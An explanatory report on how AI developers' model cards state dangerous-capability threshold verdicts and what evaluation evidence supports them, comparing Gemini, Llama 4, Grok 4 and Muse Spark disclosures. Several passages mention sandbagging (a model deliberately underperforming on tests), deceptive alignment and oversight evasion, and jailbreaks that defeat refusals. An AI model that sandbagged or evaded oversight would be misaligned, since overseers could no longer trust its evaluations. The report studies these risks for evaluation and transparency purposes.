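# Threshold verdicts and reported evaluation data in frontier AI model cards

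## How a capability verdict is reached and what evidence can stand behind it

A model card is a public document in which an AI developer describes a model's purpose, limitations and performance in safety tests. Some developers call it a system card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the laboratory's model cards as a source of essential information on a model's limitations, safeguards and safety performance.

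Cards for the most capable models, often called frontier models, tend to also state whether the model could give serious help to someone planning, say, a biological attack or a computer attack. That statement refers to the developer's safety framework, a published policy that names the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and commits it to certain steps if a model has them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member firm has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

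Developers state whether a model reached a threshold because their own release decisions depend on the answer. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If a model reaches one of the main misuse thresholds, the company must first judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that others can assess. When the company finds that a model has reached no threshold, it is therefore also clearing its own model to proceed.

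The public may see only the conclusion of a capability evaluation. ConductAtlas, a site that publishes analysis of company documents, reproduces a passage on cyber attacks from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. Google wrote there that the model had reached an early warning level but "still does not reach the levels of uplift required". Taken alone, that sentence is a bare verdict, a conclusion without the results behind it. Reported evaluation data, by contrast, means scores together with the details a reader needs to interpret them. Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards.

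### From a written threshold to a verdict

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). Its Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns uplift, or how much a model improves what a person can do compared with the tools they already had. Under the current definition, a model reaches this level if its help with high-impact attacks is "sufficient" to cause additional expected harm on a "severe" scale. The definition does not quantify "sufficient" or "severe".

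An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), issued in February, set a numerical threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reached that level if it cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. The current definition instead compares the model with a world without generative AI. When Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework that September, it said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest handling. The new wording is closer to the harm people worry about, but it is harder to check against a measurement than a tenfold cut in cost.

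Turning a definition into a test requires deciding what an attack consists of and where a model would help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes this step in unusual detail. Staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. They split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions inside the target. One or two experts per case then estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. With so few experts per case, choosing different ones could shift the estimates, and the report includes none of the figures.

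Google DeepMind cannot directly test whether a model would help to disable a power grid, so it uses a proxy called the "key skills" benchmark. Each exercise is a contained hacking problem with a hidden item for the model to capture, and the problems cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying undetected. The company reasons that AI would make sophisticated attacks cheaper by fully or partly automating these skills. This is plausible, but a test of skills can miss other limits on real attackers, such as patience, money or knowledge of a particular target, as well as routes to harm that look nothing like past attacks.

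Scoring can require judgment. A challenge counts as solved if at least one of the model's independent attempts succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro solved two challenges by a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as successes. That was the cautious choice, but a different team could defensibly have published a lower score.

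Google DeepMind compares the score with an alert threshold set below the CCL. Crossing it is a warning that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Gemini 3 Pro crossed it, solving 11 of the 12 hard challenges, but the report does not include the threshold's value. The 2026 framework lets the company base an alert threshold on expert opinion as well as test results, and reset it when the company judges that models remain far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. This flexibility is useful because a threshold that every new model crosses no longer works as a warning. But without seeing the old and new values, an outside reader cannot tell whether the company had a sound reason to change the threshold or did so for its own convenience.

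After the alert, cybersecurity specialists examined the results to determine whether the model had reached the CCL. They had preliminary results from a newer set of 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, and the company took this as confirmation that the model was below the level. The report does not give the number of completed challenges that would have led the experts to the opposite conclusion.

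The verdict was "CCL not reached". Google DeepMind also has an intermediate verdict, "cannot rule out", for cases where the evidence is not enough to show that a model is below the threshold, and it applies safeguards accordingly. OpenAI has a similar practice. In August 2026 it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, a level above the "high" one it had assigned to earlier models.

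These verdicts can change without any change to the model. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but decided after further analysis that it had not. Deep Think had still crossed the alert threshold in that field. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross that alert threshold, but it was assessed under a revised framework that the company describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. A reader unaware of the revision might conclude that the newer model was less capable in this area. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its 2026 framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and this seems true of every stage described above.

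### What a reader needs in order to test a verdict

Five kinds of detail matter most when assessing the evidence behind a capability verdict. The table illustrates them with RE-Bench, a collection of machine learning research tasks that take a human engineer several hours each. Google DeepMind supplied all five for this test in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

| Detail | Question it answers | Google DeepMind's RE-Bench test of Gemini 3 Pro |
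|---|---|---|
| Score | How well did the model do? | About double the Gemini 2.5 models' score on two tasks, and similar scores on the others |
| Baseline | How well do people or earlier models do on the same test? | A human-written solution to each task, and the Gemini 2.5 models |
| Elicitation | What prompting, tools and computing effort did the testers use to bring out the model's full ability? | An existing scaffold (software that lets a model work in steps and use tools), with minimal changes |
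| Attempts | How many independent tries did the model get? | 16 per task, with a limit of two hours each |
| Uncertainty | How far might the score move if the testers ran the test again? | 95% confidence intervals, estimated from 24 runs |

Leaving out any one of these can change how readers interpret the rest. The same report illustrates this for baselines with a study of whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. Some of the 610 participants talked with a chatbot about an assigned topic, and others read flashcards with common arguments about it. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro shifted beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did, and the difference was statistically significant. There was no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A card that reported only the flashcard comparison would suggest a worrying new ability, while one that reported only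 the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro would suggest that little had changed.

Developers differ a good deal in how many of the five they publish. Researchers have drawn up a longer checklist, STREAM, for reporting evaluations.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can break into that system, but a failure may have causes other than lack of ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

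Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project named Naptime then built better scaffolding, with which the same model exploited 71% of those flaws with one attempt at each and all of them with several. The first testers may have reported their result accurately, but a reader who took it as the limit of the model's ability would have been badly wrong.

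Models have improved enormously since, but it is not clear that the gap between a quick test and a determined effort has closed. According to Axios, Slater, whose company sells continuous red teaming (testing AI systems by simulated attack), said that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through additional training and human expertise. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but if it is right, a month of specialist work can produce results that a standard run of the underlying model would not.

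Besides weak elicitation, a broken test environment can lower a score, and so can sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Google DeepMind looked for both problems in Gemini 3 Pro. It checked samples of transcripts for spurious failures, with an automated search for 12 kinds of fault such as tool errors. Staff found transcripts in which the model was clearly aware that it was in an artificial setting, but none in which it sandbagged. Checks like these make a low score more believable.

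This may undermine a verdict of "not reached" less for misuse than the argument about bounds first suggests. A misuse threshold concerns what an attacker could get out of a model, so testers do not have to find the model's absolute limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it would be enough in principle for testers to be better than any likely attacker at finding dangerous uses. They doubt that current testers are, and they point out that testers lose their advantage if attackers obtain the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run and modify it freely. Google DeepMind warns that other actors may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative.

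Setting the alert threshold well below the danger level is one form of that conservatism, because a moderate failure of elicitation then matters less. Barnett and Thiergart object that such a buffer works only if warning signs appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability, and they see little reason to assume they will. A better elicitation method, for instance, could bring out both at once. On this view, a developer needs to defend the size of its buffer as well as the score, and readers can judge that defence only if the developer publishes both the buffer size and the score.

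### Three things to verify

A reader may doubt any of three things about a verdict, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

No model card, however detailed, can prove that the developer ran the test as described. A reader can look for inconsistencies, and can repeat the test if the tasks and the model are both available. Otherwise the reader must trust the developer or somebody who had access. Google DeepMind brought in outside testers, whom it does not name, for Gemini 3 Pro and found their cyber results consistent with its own. But those groups used their own methods on a similar earlier version of the model, so their work lends some support to the conclusion without confirming that the key skills benchmark ran as the company reported. Another possibility is an attestation, a statement by an independent party that it has seen the withheld details and found them adequate.

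A good document gives readers all they need to check whether the result supports the verdict: the score, the level that would have triggered the opposite verdict, and the reasoning that connects them. If it gives only the verdict, they have nothing to check. Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero out of 13 realistic attacks plainly fits "not reached", but without a published cut-off, a reader cannot tell whether the model missed the CCL narrowly or by a long way.

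Even if a developer runs its test perfectly and interprets the score correctly, it could have set the threshold at a level that does not correspond to real danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that it had chosen its CCLs to be conservative and that it was unclear how far they would translate into harm in the real world. More test scores of the same kind will not resolve that, but trials with people can help. For biological risks, Google DeepMind considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work either with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. The Gemini 3 Pro report has no comparable trial for cyber attacks. Slater told Axios that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment, and wanted future benchmarks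 to measure longer attacks in settings that resemble working networks, as well as the effort and money each attack requires.

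## Gemini 2.5 Pro: one model documented first without and then with results

Google documented Gemini 2.5 Pro several times in the months after its launch in March 2025. The first document included no results from tests for dangerous capabilities, but later ones included many. Google also updated the model during this period, but the reporting changed much more, so the documents allow a fairly clean comparison of what readers can learn with and without evaluation results.

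### When the results first appeared

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". Until a card appeared, outsiders had no evidence of the tests other than Google's statement.

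Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, about three weeks after launching the model. The card included scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and figures on how often the model broke Google's content rules. It gave no scores or verdict on dangerous capabilities, though Google said it had run evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework and promised a report "coming soon".

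An update to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated May 9, gives verdicts and results for all four of the framework's risk areas. Google notes in the update that it corrected a chart and a headline figure for machine learning research. It also replaced its scores for deceptive alignment (a model's ability to evade human oversight) with scores from newer versions of the tests. Since these changes were to figures already published, an earlier version with results must have appeared between April 16 and May 9.

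Google most likely published the results on Monday, April 28, about five weeks after the launch. News coverage of a sister model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned that Google had released a more detailed safety report that Monday, and OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, dates the Flash story to April 29.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on the whole model family, followed on June 17, and a fuller model card on June 27.

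| Date (2025) | Document | Evidence on dangerous capabilities | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | None | None | Nothing |
| April 16 | First model card | A mention of Frontier Safety Framework tests | Google reported running such tests, with an unknown outcome |
| May 9 | Updated card | Seven verdicts, with scores or charts in each risk area | The model had crossed the cyber alert threshold but, in Google's judgement, no CCL |
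| June 17 | Technical report | Newer cyber and machine learning results, with the number of attempts and more on elicitation | How hard Google had tried, and how far the cyber scores had risen since May |
| June 27 | Fuller card | Biology and chemistry scores with confidence intervals, next to those of earlier Gemini models | The model did better than its predecessors, but perhaps not better than experts |

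### Comparing the versions

Google later changed some of the figures it had reported for the same version of the model. In April it reported that the March version was 12.6% better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at following instructions while staying safe, but in May it put the improvement at 4.3%. Google explained that it had improved its evaluations and that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. That is a legitimate reason, but it shows that readers who do not know the method can learn little from such a percentage.

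Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on Google's hard cyber challenges rose between May and June. On May 6, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced a new version of the model with stronger coding abilities. That version and the March one each solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the key skills benchmark, which Google then called its "comprehensive" benchmark. In the June technical report, Google reported 6 of 12 and described the model's aptitude at these challenges as "surprisingly high". Google's other hacking tests had become nearly useless for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 challenges in the easy set, 11 of 13 in the medium set and 1 of 13 in the hard set, and the previous generation's results were similar.

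The technical report also shows that Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the other models 10 to 30. One success is enough to solve a challenge, so part of the gain in key skills scores over older models may have come from the extra attempts. The May card doesn't give the number of attempts for the cyber tests, so its readers cannot tell how much of the rise from four to six, if any, came from extra attempts rather than a better model.

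The machine learning results are harder to follow. Google scored the RE-Bench research tasks on a scale where 0 is a weak solution supplied to the model and 1 is a good solution by a human. The formula is (*y* − *s*)/(*r* − *s*), where *y* is the model's score, *s* is the weak solution's and *r* is the human's. In the May card, Google reported an average of 0.73 but also wrote that the model achieved roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. Google had recalculated the 0.73 figure with a method from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The method takes the best of several runs, which may explain the gap, but Google did not reconcile the two numbers.

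By June the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. Google disclosed in the technical report that its alert threshold for RE-Bench was above human performance. It reasoned that the tasks are short and need little context, so AI systems should match people on them early. In May, Google had judged that the model probably could not speed up AI research by much because it performed poorly compared with experts. The newer argument is reasonable, because RE-Bench covers only a small part of AI research and the relevant CCL requires a model to automate all of it. But Google does not say in the report when it chose the threshold, so readers cannot tell whether it had already seen the scores.

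The documents also show which version of the model each result came from, and some verdicts rest on tests of an older version. Google repeated only some of the cyber tests for the May 6 version. In the other three areas, it reasoned that because the March version had not reached an alert threshold, a slightly newer model was unlikely to have reached a CCL. The technical report covers versions up to June 17, yet its deceptive alignment results come from the March version. Reusing older results avoids repeating every test for every update, but it relies on the kind of safety buffer that Barnett and Thiergart question.

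### Seven identical verdicts

A later version of Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) adds a sentence to the introduction that was not in the June 17 version, stating that the model "did not reach any of the Critical Capability Levels in any area". Google mentions only much further on, in the detailed results, that the model had crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach Level 1 itself, so it was testing cyber capabilities more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

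Both statements are true, but a person who read only the introduction would miss the one result that led Google to change its plans.

The summary table has a similar weakness. All seven of its verdicts are "CCL not reached", but they cover at least three different situations. In cyber uplift, the model had reached the alert threshold. In most of the other areas, it had been tested and stayed below that threshold. For the CCL on speeding up AI development, for instance by doubling the rate of progress, Google had no dedicated test and inferred the answer it gives in the text, "Likely no", from the RE-Bench results. A reader who had only the table would probably give all seven verdicts the same weight.

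### What a human baseline adds

Google's verdict on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons drew on two kinds of evidence. The first was six sets of multiple-choice questions from outside groups. One tested virology, three came from LAB-Bench, a collection on laboratory biology, and two covered biology and chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. Google ran each set 100 times and shuffled the answers each time, so that a model could not gain by favouring a particular position. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best earlier Gemini model on all six sets by statistically significant margins.

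Google reasoned that the knowledge tested by these questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a low score would be reassuring but a high score would not show much about the risk. To apply this reasoning, a reader has to know what counts as a low score. The June 27 card gave no basis for judging this because it compared the model only with other Gemini models. Its confidence intervals can help show that a new model is better than an old one, but not whether either performs well by human standards.

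In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a study of three developers' reports using the STREAM checklist. They added a comparison missing from Google's chart by plotting published scores for human experts on the same six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

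This took little new work, because Google's May card already cites the papers that contain the expert scores for the virology test and LAB-Bench. Reed and colleagues say developers could make many such improvements just by looking up a benchmark's original paper.

Reed and colleagues also caution that the human experts took a harder version of the virology test. The experts had to identify every correct answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose only one. OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% on a single-answer version and 44% when the test's makers used the harder format. The experts would presumably have scored higher on the easier version too, so the virology comparison favors Gemini. Reed and colleagues note no such mismatch for the other five tests.

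The added baseline weakens one of the two kinds of evidence for Google's verdict. If the model had scored well below experts on the multiple-choice tests, that would have been good evidence that it lacked the relevant knowledge. Its scores were at or near expert level, so the verdict has to rest mainly on the open-ended questions. In these, specialists judged the model's answers on steps that a person would have to complete to cause harm. They found some answers precise and "potentially actionable", but concluded that the model did not consistently or completely help with all of the most difficult steps.

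Open-ended questions may well be the better test, since they are closer to what an attacker would ask, but they are also the hardest part for readers to check. Google published no scores for them, and it did not give the number of questions or specialists or say what counted as helping "consistently". Its own open-ended questions did not cover chemical weapons, although its outside testers included chemistry in their assessments.

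None of this shows that the verdict was wrong. To reach the CCL, a model would have to give a poorly resourced actor enough help to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties, and answering laboratory questions as well as an expert falls far short of that. But the model also did not cross Google's alert threshold in this area, so a model can apparently rival experts on most of these tests without triggering an alert. Google may have good reasons for this, but it has not said what would trigger one.

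### The dispute over timing

Critics objected to both the delay and the thin first card. Nolan and Kahn trace the complaint to Google's public promises. At the White House in July 2023, the company pledged to publish reports on major new models, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at an AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul pledge exempts details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

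The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, which left room for argument about when a report was due. Google's position was that it would publish one technical report per model family, after general release. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, says that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Whether a report was due therefore depends largely on whether a publicly available "preview" counts as a release. For the purpose of warning people about risks, it seems hard to deny that it does, because someone who wants help with an attack can use the model whatever the company calls it.

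Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, was among the sharpest critics. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote him calling the April card "meager" and part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing before the launch, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until general release. A Google spokesperson said that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate" and that a more detailed report would follow.

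Google published the promised results and the technical report, but it is less clear whether the company had tested for dangerous capabilities before the launch. In its April 2 statement, Google mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which the April card lists separately from Frontier Safety Framework tests. But the card also includes the framework tests among activities held "prior to release". In the May card, Google removed that phrase and took the framework tests out of the list. It also wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL.

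The May wording is consistent with two explanations. Google may have relied on the older model's results at launch and finished testing the new model afterwards, which its system of alert thresholds leaves room for, or it may have completed the tests in time and been slow to write them up. None of these documents includes the test dates, so Bankston's first suggestion remains neither confirmed nor refuted. Either way, the March version was the one that crossed the cyber alert threshold, and the public had been using it for about a month before Google published that result.

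Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that Google had released so little information, weeks after the launch, that it was impossible to verify the company's safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Dataconomy, which reported both comments, adds that the experts faulted the card for not mentioning the Frontier Safety Framework. A copy of the April 16 card does mention the framework but gives no results for it, so Wildeford's main criticism still applied. Google's general response that week, given to Fortune, was that fuller documents were on the way. Within a month it had published enough for an outsider to check some of its reasoning, as Reed and colleagues later did.

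In August 2025, even after the results were public, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They criticised the delay, the "minimal" first card and the lack of detail about outside evaluations, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the outside testers for each release and give the dates of their work.

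By then Google no longer needed to promise a fuller report. It replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested its models, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". It gave no dates. The outside groups described in the technical report spent a number of weeks testing the version that Google released on May 6. Their work therefore came too late to inform the March launch, and they did not test the final version. Google wrote that these groups included civil society and commercial organisations, but did not mention a government institute in that description. These documents do not show whether the UK institute tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public could use it.

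## Llama 4 and Grok 4: a statement without scores, and scores without a capability threshold

Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left readers without results for only a few weeks. In 2025, Meta and xAI left gaps that lasted longer. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons but published no scores. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published Grok 4's scores on tests of weapons-related biology, some far above those of human experts, but had published no capability threshold to compare them with.

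### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In a model card passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, Meta listed "CBRNE (Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosive materials) helpfulness" among the critical risks that it gave extra attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, closely paraphrased Meta's description of its tests, saying that Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors" who wanted to use such weapons.

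In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven developers had disclosed about tests for dangerous capabilities. It summarized Meta's disclosures on biology and chemistry for Llama 4 as "Minimal details" and "No quantitative results", and gave the same two marks for cyber attacks. It found no tests of whether Llama 4 could speed up AI research or scheme against its developers. Meta spent about one page on dangerous capabilities, compared with eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though page counts are a crude measure.

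A reader of the card could not learn:

- which chemical and biological tests Meta ran, or how many
- how Llama 4 scored, and how experts or other models scored on the same tests
- whether the testers had turned off the model's refusals
- how much effort went into elicitation, and how many attempts the model got
- where Meta placed the model on its own scale of risk

The Llama 4 card gave no risk rating, so it lacked even a verdict. For the earlier Llama 3.1, Meta had at least concluded that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) quotes that sentence as an example of vague reporting.

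Meta could have reported Llama 4's risk level using version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, which defined moderate, high and critical risk thresholds. In the framework, Meta committed to stop developing any model that reached the critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. A reader could infer from Llama 4's release that Meta did not think it faced an unmitigated critical risk, but could not tell from the card whether the company had rated the model moderate or high.

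The gap was more serious for Llama 4 than for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because Meta released the model's weights. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta's copy of the card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, allows developers to fine-tune the model (train it further) for additional languages. Someone with the weights can also run the model without Meta's filters or train it to stop refusing requests. To judge the risk, readers therefore most needed to know what Llama 4 could do without any safeguards.

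### Grok 4's scores and xAI's limits

xAI also began by publishing nothing. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on August 20, and on biology it was much more informative than Meta's card. xAI removed the model's safeguards before testing what it could do, and ran most of the tests on two versions: one for software developers, who reach it through an interface called the API, and one for users of the Grok website and apps.

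| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4, API | Grok 4, web | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Solve practical problems in virology experiments | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-bench | Find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 87% | 88% | 61% |
| WMDP-Chem | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 83% | 85% | 43% |

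xAI gave the first two baselines in the Grok 4 card. The two for WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published eight months later.

xAI called biology the "area of highest concern" and described Grok 4's performance on VCT and BioLP-bench as superhuman. Grok 4's lead over experts on VCT may be smaller than it looks, because the experts took a harder question format and xAI did not specify which format Grok 4 took. xAI also left out the picture-based questions. On BioLP-bench the lead was only six to nine percentage points, which is hard to judge because the card has no confidence intervals or number of attempts. Still, readers of the card could see that the model knew a great deal about dangerous biology.

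It is much harder to find out what followed from that. In the *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) issued on the same day as the card, the company named VCT, BioLP-bench and WMDP as tests it uses, but attached no limit to any of them. The framework has two numerical conditions for releasing a model, and both concern how the model behaves:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" biology and chemistry questions, from a set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
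- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie.

Under these rules, Grok 4 could have scored 100% on every test in the table and still qualified for release. xAI cited the scores as its reason for adding filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. But it published no score at which it would add such filters or consider them insufficient.

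xAI had considered something closer to a limit on scores. xAI's *2025.02.10 RMF Draft* (2025) has a table of thresholds with placeholder values, "e.g. 15%" for VCT and "e.g. 65%" for WMDP-Bio. xAI's *2025.02.20 RMF Draft* (2025) has the same example for VCT. The table follows a list of safeguards, so xAI may have meant these as limits on what the model would answer with its safeguards on. In either case, the August framework did not include them.

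There is a reasonable case for limiting behaviour instead. Knowledge of virology also helps people who develop vaccines, and xAI wrote in the card that a high score means greater capability to enable weapons development but "not necessarily increased risk". Risk depends more directly on what a malicious user can get out of the released product. But this defence only works if xAI shows that it met its behavioural limits. It did so on MASK, where Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time, just inside a very generous limit, but the card gives no result for restricted questions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out this omission and argues that meeting the limit would be little evidence of safety anyway. The version on the newsletter AI Lab Watch adds that xAI did not specify whether the limit applies when users try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, which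 could easily make an otherwise passing model fail.

### Why tests with and without safeguards answer different questions

When a model with its safeguards on scores poorly on a biology test, the cause may be a lack of knowledge or refusals to answer. Testing it without safeguards distinguishes between the two, but the resulting score doesn't measure how often the released product would help.

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much harm a model could do if someone jailbreaks it, fine-tunes it or steals its weights, while tests with safeguards show whether the protections work, including under attack. If a developer publishes only reassuring refusal rates, readers can't judge what would happen if the refusals failed. And if a weak model looks safe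 only because its capabilities are limited, its safeguards may be untested when the developer reuses them in a more capable successor.

The group illustrated this with four models released in 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, whose questions are mild enough that models usually answer them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

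| Model | Correct answers on WMDP-Chem | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Knowledge scores alone don't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and refusal rates alone don't distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a jailbroken o1 would provide far more chemistry knowledge than Gemini. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 was suitable for release through an API as long as OpenAI kept its weights secure, and that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. They chose their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, arbitrarily and described the exercise as a proof of concept. It works well as one because it shows that both measures are needed to tell the three situations apart.

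xAI did publish both kinds of result for Grok 4. With its safeguards on, the model answered no more than 1% of harmful requests, even under jailbreaks, though it went along with 14% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test in which models use tools and take actions. But the harmful requests covered crime in general, and xAI did not report biology separately. Readers therefore knew how well Grok 4 could answer hard virology questions and how rarely it helped with crime overall, but not how often it would help with a biological weapon.

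xAI relied on outside testers to conclude that Grok 4 was less capable than a human professional at carrying out a whole cyber attack. It did not name the testers or publish their results.

Bowen and colleagues also think that every developer should, at a minimum, disclose whether its model exceeds dangerous capability thresholds that it specified in advance, and should consider publishing the raw scores. By this standard, Meta did neither for Llama 4. xAI published scores for Grok 4 but did not disclose whether the model exceeded any such threshold.

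### Muse Spark: Meta publishes its results

A year after Llama 4, Meta changed its practice and promised a new series of reports that would include its evaluation results, its reasons for releasing a model and the problems it had not yet solved. The first, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers the model behind the Meta AI assistant.

In the report, Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological threats, because Meta could not rule out that releasing the model would materially contribute to an attack. After adding safeguards, it put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower" and released the model. The company ran its capability tests on the model itself and its refusal tests on the deployed system.

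| Test | Muse Spark | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, correct answers | 49.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, correct answers | 88.4% | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| WMDP-Chem, correct answers | 85.6% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| BioTIER, dangerous biology requests refused | 98.0% | 75.4% | 59.2% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 99.4% | 88.4% | 96.6% |

These figures support the argument for publishing both kinds of result. The three models score about the same on tests of hazardous biology knowledge, but they differ greatly in how often they refuse to share it. Meta's scorecard leaves unclear whether the company tested its rivals' models with all their safeguards in place, so the comparison of refusals may be uneven. Meta omitted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from the knowledge tests because it refused so many questions that its score would have been a poor measure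 of its knowledge.

Meta took similar care with some of its cyber comparisons. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. Meta notes in a footnote that Anthropic's figure covers 37 of the 40 challenges, while its own covers all of them. This makes the comparison imperfect, but three missing challenges are too few to explain the difference.

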